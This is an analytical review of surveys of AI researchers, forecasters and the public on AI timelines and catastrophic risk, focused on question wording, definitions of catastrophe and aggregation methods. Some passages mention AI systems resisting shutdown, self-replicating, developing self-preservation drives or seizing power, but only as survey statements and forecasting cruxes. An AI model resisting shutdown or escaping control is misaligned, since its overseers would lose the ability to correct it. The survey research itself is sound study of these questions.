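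These effects distort comparisons over time less, because AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly identical. In the later survey, the fitted curves for tasks reached 50% after 34 years for people who gave probabilities and after 17 years for people who gave dates. Grace and colleagues point out that even 34 years is shorter than the 37 years they got in 2022 from both groups combined. The forecasts for jobs also moved earlier between the two surveys, by 48 years. The forecasts therefore imply faster progress than before whichever version of the question is used, although the expected date depends on the version.

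### What counts as a catastrophe

In all these cases different people described nearly the same event. The headline figures from ESPAI, LEAP and the Delphi study concern events that differ greatly in size:

| Survey | What counts | When | What respondents assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction | no date | High-level machine intelligence exists | 5% (median) |
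| ESPAI, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | no date, or within 100 years | No stated scenario | 5% or 10% (medians) |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI-related deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years | by 2030, or by 2100 | Rapid AI progress | 1% by 2030, 10% by 2100 (medians) |
| Delphi study, 2025 | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | within five years | No new safeguards | 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (mean) |

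One person could give all of the answers in the last column without contradicting herself, so they don't show that the Delphi experts are the most frightened. She might think the least severe event, a cyberattack that costs $100 billion, is quite likely by 2030, 800 million deaths by then are very unlikely, and extinction or permanent loss of control is a modest risk over the long run.

The definitions also cannot be ranked from mildest to worst, so they don't show which percentage should be highest. If an AI system took permanent control of the world but killed few people, ESPAI's respondents would count it, but LEAP's would not. An engineered plague that killed 900 million people and left the rest to rebuild would count for LEAP and the Delphi study, but not as extinction or permanent disempowerment. Extinction in 2200 would count only under the ESPAI questions that set no deadline.

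The XPT gives a better idea of how much the threshold matters, because the same people answered for two thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, but a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. For superforecasters the figures were 1% and 9%. Lowering the threshold multiplied the experts' figure by about three and the superforecasters' by nine. It also changed how far apart the groups seemed, since the experts' figure was six times the superforecasters' for extinction but only about twice as high for catastrophe.

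The Delphi study's scale has a related problem. Experts rated very different kinds of harm on the same five levels, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions at each level may not be equally severe. "Authoritarian lock-in", a dictatorship nobody can remove, counted as catastrophic alongside a million deaths, though it might be closer in severity to a hundred million. If two experts both gave a catastrophe a 20% chance, one may have been picturing a financial loss and the other the end of democracy. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and the 10% line as a reference level for comparing risks.

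### Predicting a vote instead of an event

LEAP's early surveys included a question about three possible worlds at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. The Forecasting Research Institute announced the first results in November 2025 and said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

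The institute had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress. This was sensible because the institute can count the votes and score the forecasts even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. But a predicted share of votes isn't a probability, so the experts' answers don't show how likely they thought each scenario was. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she'll win.

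Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks that if it happens, 90% of the panel will choose "rapid", and that if it doesn't, 10% will choose it anyway. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 10% = 28%.

Conversely, if a panellist with the same opinion of her colleagues answered 23%, she would believe that the chance of rapid progress was only about 16%. The institute scores answers to this question by squared error, as in the Brier score, so the best answer is the expected share. If it scored them by the absolute difference between forecast and result, the best answer for the first panellist would be 10%, the share she thinks most likely. Few people work out which answer would score best in the middle of a long survey.

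Readers also can't convert an expert's answer into a probability without knowing how that expert expects the panel to judge. Someone who sees an even chance of rapid progress, and expects the whole panel to recognise it if it happens, would answer 50%. Someone who is certain that progress will fall midway between two scenarios and split the panel in half would also answer 50%.

A reader of the results first objected that the institute had left out the words "best matching". Panellists have to choose the nearest of three descriptions, so a vote for "rapid" doesn't mean that AI has done everything in that description. One of the researchers agreed to add the words. The reader then objected that the percentages weren't probabilities, and after several exchanges a second critic worked through the mathematics and raised the issue with the team. By early December 2025 the institute had changed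 both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The corrected description is accurate, but it is still unclear what respondents thought they were answering. The question ran to three and a half pages with the scenarios, and a superforecaster on the panel said he had misread it. If many people gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original 23% may have been closer to their beliefs than the corrected sentence suggests. One of the researchers replied that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings, and that the criticism did not greatly affect the results. He also defended asking about the panel, arguing that a stubborn person who will always vote "rapid" can still make a useful forecast of what everyone else will say.

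The second critic proposed asking experts how likely they think each scenario is and, separately, which one they expect the panel to choose most often. Only the prediction about the panel could be scored, but readers want the experts' own probabilities. Asking both seems worth the extra minute, at least for a question that people will quote on its own.

The first critic also complained that even the slowest scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, which might lead people to treat a good deal of progress as the minimum. The correction didn't address this. The researchers answered that "best matching" covered slower outcomes too, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Giving a random half of the panel a fourth, slower scenario would have shown whether the lowest option affected answers about the others.

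### Turning many answers into one

Even when everyone understands the question, the reported risk depends on how researchers combine the answers. Suppose five experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is about 17%.

A third method, the geometric mean of odds, first turns each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). For 20% that is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The five odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. Multiplying them gives about 0.0000002, and the fifth root of that is 0.046. Turning this back into a probability gives 0.046/1.046, or about 4%.

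The methods differ most in how they respond to extreme answers:

| The five answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% | 5% | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| The lowest becomes 0.001% | 5% | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| The lowest becomes 0% | 5% | 17.2% | 0% |
| The highest becomes 99% | 5% | 25.0% | 9.6% |

The median describes the typical expert and is the same in every row. The mean is the right figure for someone who believes that one of the five experts is correct but has no idea which. It hardly changes when a sceptic lowers her estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, although she has become a hundred times more confident that nothing will happen. The geometric mean of odds takes that confidence into account. Adamczewski calls this method theoretically appealing but advises using it only if extreme predictions deserve to be taken at face value.

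The "1 in X" experiment is a reason for caution here because it suggests that an answer scale can shift people's answers from one tiny probability to another. The superforecasters in the XPT gave probabilities of AI-caused extinction by 2100 that differed by a factor of up to 100 billion, not counting those who answered exactly zero. If researchers combine the answers using the geometric mean of odds, a single zero makes the group's estimate zero, as long as nobody answers 100%. They can first replace the most extreme answers with milder ones, but then the result depends heavily on the cutoff they choose.

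### Adamczewski's reanalysis of ESPAI

Tom Adamczewski used the 2023 data to test how much such choices affect ESPAI's dates. Grace and colleagues had averaged the researchers' fitted curves separately for tasks and jobs. Adamczewski combined the two sets of answers with equal weight, took the median of the curves instead of the mean, and used curves flexible enough to pass through all three of a person's answers.

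| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every job, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and jobs combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation of the original method puts the 50% date for jobs six years before the published 2116.)

The new curves barely changed the combined result. Most of the original curves fitted acceptably, but some fitted badly. One researcher had given a 90% chance within 150 years, and the original curve put it at 99.98%.

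Taking the median made more difference, mainly to the early and late dates. A minority of researchers who expect rapid progress pull the mean above the median for the early years, and a minority of doubters pull it below the median for the late years. The median therefore rises more steeply, which makes the forecast look more certain. Adamczewski has very little confidence that using the median is an improvement, and chose it partly because it gives the same result whether one combines years or probabilities. A mean of the years themselves would be useless. For jobs, the mean answer for a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, because a few people entered enormous numbers.

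The median can also mislead when opinion is polarised. Adamczewski found one large cluster of researchers who put the chance of all jobs being automated by 2080 or 2100 near 0%, and another who put it near 100%. If 51% of people are in the lower cluster, the median is close to zero, but it can jump towards 100% if a few of them change their minds.

The 50% date moved from 2047 to 2073 almost entirely because he included the jobs answers. When he analysed tasks and jobs separately, his methods gave much the same 50% dates as the original methods. One could object that 2073 doesn't answer any question the researchers were asked, and that averaging two inconsistent answers doesn't make them consistent. He replies that the original analysis already averages people who gave dates with people who gave probabilities, and that readers will remember one date regardless.

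He has some evidence for this. Among the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the survey, seven gave a date for tasks or jobs. Six gave only the date for tasks, 2047, and one also gave the date for jobs, 2116, so someone who learned about the survey from these articles would probably see only the earlier date.

Adamczewski would rather people reported two points on the curve, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, than a single year. He also wants them to report the range of opinion, which the narrow band around the average in the original graphs doesn't show. That band is a margin of error for the average, and it shrinks as more people answer, however much they disagree. A quarter of the researchers put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

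## How the public, AI researchers and safety specialists differ

Wording can change people's answers substantially, so the fairest way to compare two groups is to ask them the same questions. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report on surveys that did this for Pew in 2024, with 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. They found the experts by listing authors and presenters from 21 conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. There is no full list of AI experts to weight the sample against, so the expert results describe only those who replied.

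| Answer | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over 20 years will be positive | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 24% | 76% |
| AI will have a positive impact on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
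| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | about 60% | 56% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

The public and experts differ widely on AI's benefits and its effect on jobs, but they largely agree about false information, bias and regulation. Experts who like the technology don't necessarily trust the people in charge of it. Similar shares of experts (57%) and the public (55%) wanted more control over AI in their own lives.

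A small part of the gap exists because most of the experts were men. Among male experts, 63% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with only 36% of female experts. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, so the sex ratio explains roughly 6 of the 39 points between experts and the public. Female experts were still three times as likely as American women in general to expect a positive impact (36% against 12%).

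Experience with chatbots could explain more of the difference, since nearly all the experts had used one, compared with a third of the public. But among people who had used one, 61% of experts found it extremely or very helpful, compared with 33% of the public, so trying a chatbot isn't enough to make the two groups agree. Perhaps experts have more work that chatbots are good at, such as writing code.

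### Experts see more benefit, and somewhat less harm

The London survey of AI researchers also found them more positive about AI than the public. O'Donovan and colleagues took some of their questions from British surveys of the public in 2023. Eighty-seven percent of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

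The two groups were much closer on harms. Both groups' top three choices from a list were false information, misuse of personal data and cybercrime. The public's next choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact. The researchers worked in 92 countries and answered about a year later than the British public, so small differences mean little, though the team found that researchers based in Britain didn't differ much from the rest.

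A question about training data shows how "don't know" answers can create a gap between the public and researchers. 47% of university researchers and 43% of industry researchers said AI companies should need creators' explicit permission before training models on their text or images. Among the British public, 37% said the same, but a quarter answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Excluding "don't know" answers, the figure is 49% for the public and roughly 45% to 50% for researchers.

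Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, allow a more exact test of where the gap comes from. They put the 71 statements from their German survey to 119 academic AI researchers as well as to the public. Each person rated 15 of the statements, and the team converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100:

| Average rating | Experts | Public |
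|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 25 | 13 |
| Personal risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

Even the experts' overall rating was slightly negative, since the list included statements such as "AI considers humans as a threat". The researchers then fitted a formula for each group that predicts a person's rating of overall value from the same person's ratings of risk and benefit:

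- Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Brauner and colleagues emphasise that the public gives risk nearly twice as much weight as the experts do, but this difference doesn't explain the average gap. Putting the public's ratings into the experts' formula gives −10.1 − 0.195 × 34.7 + 0.623 × (−5.2), or about −20, which is the value the public actually gave. The experts' lower starting point cancels out the effect of the public's heavier weight on risk.

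The gap in overall value therefore comes from the ratings themselves, mostly those of benefit. Under the experts' formula, the 20.5-point difference in perceived benefit accounts for about 13 points of overall value, and the 15.4-point difference in perceived risk accounts for about 3. Under the public's formula, the figures are about 14 and 6. This is good evidence about how the ratings relate to each other but weaker evidence about causes, because someone who likes AI may rate it as both more useful and less risky. The experts were also a convenience sample, recruited partly from the team's contacts.

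### Where experts expect more harm

The public is more pessimistic than experts about AI in general, but not about every harm. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's participants to estimate the chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The public's estimate was 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters.

Experts and superforecasters also thought that such an event, if it happens at all, has an even chance of happening by 2035. Halving their figures gives probabilities of roughly 31% and 35% by that year, so they consider the event about as likely within ten years as the public does within twenty-five.

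People can expect a technology to cause a disaster and still approve of it. Most people would say that another air crash with 50 deaths is nearly certain by 2050, and also that aircraft do more good than harm. Many AI scientists seem to think of AI this way. Bao and colleagues, whose study O'Donovan and colleagues cite, sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how much risk and benefit they saw. About 41% of the scientists saw a lot of both, compared with 21% of the public.

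That explains why experts can give a high number, but not why the public gives a lower one. One possible reason is that the public expects less of AI. Someone who thinks AI will never be good enough to run a power grid won't expect it to cause a blackout by running one badly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), experts predict much faster progress than the public does. The German experts also thought the 71 developments more likely on average. These findings are evidence that expectations differ, but not that the difference produced the 35%.

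Answers to Pew's questions about particular jobs fit this explanation. McClain and colleagues found that experts were less likely than the public to expect job losses overall, yet 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, against 33% of the public. Experts were also more likely to think today's AI would drive people around better than professional drivers do (51%, against 19% of the public). Confidence in the technology can lead people to expect more of a specific harm, such as the loss of driving jobs.

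Experts may also think of more ways for the event to happen. LEAP's forecasters mentioned failures in critical infrastructure, cyberattacks, military systems, transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. If each of these five had a 15% chance by 2050 and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%. Someone who thought of only one of them would estimate 15%. This explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could help test it by counting the routes each person mentioned when explaining their forecast.

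An earlier American survey found the reverse of LEAP's result. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 118 machine-learning researchers and 396 registered voters about 18 risks in October 2023. On average, the voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, and they gave higher probabilities for existential risks in particular. They were also keener to slow AI down. Both groups ranked the risks in broadly the same order, with existential risks among the least likely and most damaging.

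One of the 18 risks, quite close to LEAP's event, was that a system people rely on for public safety would malfunction and cause "a significant loss of life" within a decade or two. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues didn't specify a number of deaths, and they gave examples such as self-driving vehicles and disaster warnings, which may have made the failure easier to imagine. The typical participant completed 36 slider ratings, two policy questions and a page about themselves in ten minutes. That leaves less than 17 seconds per rating, so the answers may reflect feelings more than forecasts.

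The surveys sampled different kinds of experts, too. Gruetzemacher's team emailed 8,000 authors from three machine-learning conferences. The invitation mentioned AI risks, and only 1.5% finished the survey. LEAP's panel also includes economists and policy specialists. The surveys were more than two and a half years apart. Given these differences, neither result shows that the public generally gives higher or lower probabilities of harm than experts do.

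A better test would ask both groups to assume the same rapid progress in AI by 2030 before asking about the harm event. If the public's figure then rose from 35% to near the experts' 62%, different expectations about AI's abilities would explain most of the gap. If it stayed at 35%, the gap would need another explanation, such as the number of routes to disaster that people consider.

### Universities, companies and the safety field

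AI experts who work in private companies trust companies more than those at universities do. McClain and colleagues found that 39% of experts in private companies had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of those at universities. In the London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to say the public worries too much. None of the firms' researchers named environmental damage as their main worry, compared with 2% of those in universities.

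However, the two groups' estimates of the danger look similar, and their median answers in ESPAI were the same. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise saw no systematic differences between the forecasts of LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Heads of the leading AI companies are an exception, since they expect considerably more progress than the median LEAP expert. Working for an AI company therefore seems to go with more trust in AI companies, but not with lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe. People who distrust these companies are also less likely to take jobs there, which may partly explain the difference in trust.

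Specialists in AI safety differ much more from other researchers. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees, who included leading figures in AI safety, to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. A quarter of them said 14% or less, a quarter said 50% or more, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Their median estimate of the year by which there would be an even chance of AI that could automate over 90% of jobs was 2033.

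ESPAI's median for a similar event within 100 years was 5%, but its question covered only AI, whereas the summit's organisers asked about any cause. People at the summit also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought most of the risk was of losing control, which might not be a bad future. Another wouldn't count it as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. The summit's 25%, like ESPAI's 5%, therefore isn't a figure for extinction alone.

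A more basic difference is how people came to be in the sample. Few people spend their careers on a danger they consider negligible, and people who expect very capable AI only in the distant future have less reason to start working on its risks now. The organisers then chose whom to invite, and some attendees kept their answers private. One attendee complained that the guest list favoured a circle of like-minded people, and an organiser replied that attendees held a wide range of views.

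This kind of selection can produce a large gap even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 1,000 researchers hear the arguments about AI risk, and 900 put the risk at 2% while 100 put it at 30%. If 1% of the 900 and 40% of the 100 go into safety work, the safety field will have 49 people, 40 of whom say 30%. The median estimate will then be 30% in the safety field, compared with 2% among the original 1,000.

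The safety field's number is higher because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field, but this selection doesn't show that the number is wrong. If the danger is real, people who studied it carefully and became convinced of it would also join. Selection affects other researchers too, since people who think AI is dangerous may avoid building it. Averaging the two groups wouldn't solve the problem, because the result would depend on how many people a pollster invited from each.

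When the summit's organisers asked attendees where the field should put more resources, 43 of the 59 wanted more for the danger of people using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent dictatorship. On average, they leaned slightly towards putting less into the danger of AI systems seizing power by themselves. Because the question was about extra resources, some may have thought the second danger just as great but less neglected. Still, the answers suggest that high estimates of existential risk include the danger of people misusing AI as well as that of AI escaping human control.

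### Field's "tool" and "agent" outlooks

To find out why estimates differ so much, Field asked his 111 experts about their beliefs and how well they knew the safety literature. These were the roughly 10% who replied to his emails. Besides NeurIPS authors, he had invited about 100 doctoral students in machine learning and about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. Most of his safety researchers came from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, where he did the study as a project.

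He took his statements from real objections. Vael Gates had earlier interviewed AI researchers about standard arguments for existential risk, and Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 transcripts. He turned the top nine into statements for his own respondents to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Seven of them bear most directly on risk:

| Statement | Share who agreed | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
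|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
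| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers, but the safety researchers differed from both groups on nearly every question. The safety researchers were also more likely to think existing methods can produce AGI, so at least part of their concern may come from expecting more of the technology.

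People who thought future AIs would be tools also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch an AI off. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". People who expected AIs to have drives for self-preservation tended to think researchers should be concerned, an outlook he calls "AI as an uncontrollable agent". These outlooks were also related to whether people wanted AGI to be built. Those who said we should build it soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who said we should never build it.

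Field found that certain beliefs go together, but this doesn't show that experts divide into the two distinct world views he describes. He linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. He doesn't report how many people held each outlook. At least 20% must fit neither neatly, because they agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them (the two shares add up to 120%).

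### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field also asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety:

- The alignment problem is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests.
- Scalable oversight means ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors.
- Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.
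- Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

A third of the experts had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. The share was 58% for scalable oversight, 63% for instrumental convergence and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the paper itself 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) It is not unusual for specialists to be unfamiliar with terms from another branch. About four in ten of the same experts didn't know what Markov random fields are, though these are a standard topic in machine learning.

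Respondents who knew less about AI safety were less worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, and that better explanations of the basic concepts would help.

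However, very few safety researchers answered, and their answers could account for much of this pattern. Field's percentages for types of career match a group of 86 people, eight of them in safety. The safety researchers' averages in the table are all whole numbers divided by seven, so they probably come from seven people. If so, their average of 1.29 on the off-switch statement means that none of them agreed with it.

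Roughly 26 of the 111 experts were familiar with scalable oversight, and about four of those agreed that we can always turn AIs off. If all seven safety researchers were among the 26 and none of them agreed, then four of the other 19 did, or 21%, compared with 41% of the experts unfamiliar with scalable oversight. The margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 21 points, so it could be due to chance. The 12-point gap for instrumental convergence was within the margin of error even with the safety researchers included. Familiarity and opinion may still be linked among AI researchers who don't specialize in safety, but this survey is too small to establish that.

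Even a firm link between knowing safety concepts and worrying about AI wouldn't show which one leads to the other. A researcher who starts to worry about losing control of AI will probably read about it and come across "instrumental convergence", while one who thinks the danger is science fiction has little reason to read about it. A third factor could also produce both, such as believing that AGI is coming soon or having friends who work on safety.

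Field's reading experiment comes closer to testing the direction. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts:

- a summary of worries about alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell;
- part of Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning about new technologies generally;
- a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*;
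- a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, which doesn't mention AGI or existential risk and served as the comparison.

Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to rule out chance. The four texts had similar effects, though participants found Russell's the most convincing.

Field's result is weak evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity is the main reason for low concern. If it were, an introduction to the arguments should have raised concern, but the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people got past it, or about 22 per text. People who have just rated a statement may also repeat their answer to seem consistent. Field interprets the small shifts as a sign that experts hold robust world views, but they are equally consistent with the texts being too short to teach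 anyone much.

Some participants clearly understood what they read but rejected it. One complained about extrapolating naively from a graph, and said that by the same logic Moore's law, the long-running trend towards smaller transistors, would lead to impossibly small transistors. More familiarity with the safety literature might not have changed this person's mind, because they objected to the reasoning.

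In the larger ESPAI survey, AI Impacts found that respondents who had barely thought about the risk gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as respondents overall. Their median should have been well below that if not knowing the subject made researchers dismiss the risk. Those who had thought about it a lot gave somewhat higher estimates, which could mean that thinking about the risk raises concern or that concerned people think about it more.

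This isn't a direct test of Field's claim either, because ESPAI respondents reported how much they had thought about the subject, while Field asked which terms people knew. Someone can think about AI's social effects for years without encountering the phrase "scalable oversight". The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament are better evidence, because they heard the arguments for concern during four months of debate and their estimates still stayed low, though they may have been wrong.

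Over half of the researchers asked in ESPAI put the public's worry down largely to misunderstanding, much as Field explains the experts' lack of worry. O'Donovan and colleagues note that scientists and policymakers have often blamed public mistrust of new technologies on ignorance, and that social research has found this explanation flawed. In the Pew results, for example, the public and the experts were about equally worried about inaccurate information from AI, although nearly all the experts had used a chatbot and most of the public hadn't.

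## What experts actually disagree about

When two experts disagree about the risks of AI, they may be disagreeing about at least five kinds of thing:

- Facts concern what is true now or was true in the past, such as whether an AI system has ever resisted being switched off.
- Forecasts concern what will happen, such as whether AI will outperform people at most paid work by 2040.
- Causal claims concern what leads to what, such as whether competition makes companies careless about safety.
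- Definitions concern what a word covers. If AI systems ran the economy well and people could still vote, some experts would say humanity had lost control and others wouldn't.
- Values concern what is good or bad, such as whether cures for most diseases would justify a 1% risk of extinction.

It helps to know whether a dispute is about facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values, because each calls for a different remedy. People can check a fact, wait to see whether a forecast comes true, and research a cause. If they are using a word differently, they can explain what they mean by it. No experiment will settle a dispute about values, so it may need a compromise.

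Researchers have looked for the source of the disagreement by bringing opponents together, analyzing experts' public statements, and using experts' forecasts to calculate where their views diverge.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned people

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI, eleven of them sceptical of the risks and eleven concerned. In the institute's 2022 tournament, every sceptic had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

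Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They call the method adversarial collaboration, because opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Over eight weeks, participants wrote forecasts, debated them on a private forum and read each other's reasons. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the main dispute. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous, and most of them questioned experts from organisations including DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

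The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this more narrowly than most, as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. AI taking permanent control of the world wouldn't count if billions of people remained alive and productive.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Range at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
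|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001–3% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 4–65% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

The groups' estimates moved slightly closer, but the sceptics' arguments probably contributed little to this. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take the risk seriously after GPT-4.

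Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either. After the project, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides. The sceptics and the concerned group each gave much the same arguments for the other side as that side gave for itself. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and it is easier to repeat an argument than to see why somebody finds it convincing. But these people had spent far more time on the question than almost anyone who answers a survey, and they still differed by a factor of more than 150.

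Opponents in other fields don't usually convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, reports that about 34% described a change in beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of that last group said they had learned when each side's theory held. The AI participants could not learn this from an experiment, because the events of this century can't be repeated under different conditions.

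### How to score a crux

Suppose a person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a possible crux a 30% chance of happening, and if it happened, she would raise her estimate to 35%. Her estimate if it doesn't happen, *x*, must then satisfy

0.3 × 35% + 0.7 × *x* = 20%,

which gives about 13.6%. She can't say that the event would alarm her and that its absence wouldn't reassure her at all. If she expected her estimate to rise on average, she should raise it now.

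Rosenberg and colleagues score a crux by how much uncertainty a person expects it to remove. A standard measure of the uncertainty in a probability *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is zero when *p* is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. In the example, her uncertainty is now *H*(20%) = 0.500. It would be 0.647 if the crux happened and 0.397 if it didn't, so she expects to be left with 0.3 × 0.647 + 0.7 × 0.397 = 0.472. The crux would remove 0.028, or 5.6% of her uncertainty. An oracle who told her whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of it.

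A score of 5.6% would have been among the better ones in the study, though it sounds low. The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on the most promising. The median score for a person's best question was 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

A startling event can still score close to zero if it is unlikely enough, as can a likely event that wouldn't change anyone's mind. In *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's published data from the study, a sceptic with the alias Eve put a 15% chance on deadly cyberattacks and widespread use of AI in the costliest attacks before 2030. Her estimate of the risk was 3% whether or not this happened, so the question scored zero for her.

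Two groups can also disagree strongly about an event that isn't a crux. The widest gap on any question was over whether the government would require tests of AI models before their release. The median concerned participant gave this an 80% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 10%. Yet each group's median estimate of the chance of the catastrophe was the same with or without the tests.

These conditional forecasts, like LEAP's, don't show what effects people think an event would have. A person might forecast a higher risk if governments pass strict AI laws, because she expects such laws only after something frightening has happened.

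### The strongest cruxes, and what has happened since

Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, one of the most useful to both groups was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If an evaluator did find this, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If not, the concerned group would be a little less worried, because a danger they had thought possible by then would not have appeared.

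Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. This is partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising it to 1%. The sceptics could therefore make large changes only in response to events they considered very unlikely.

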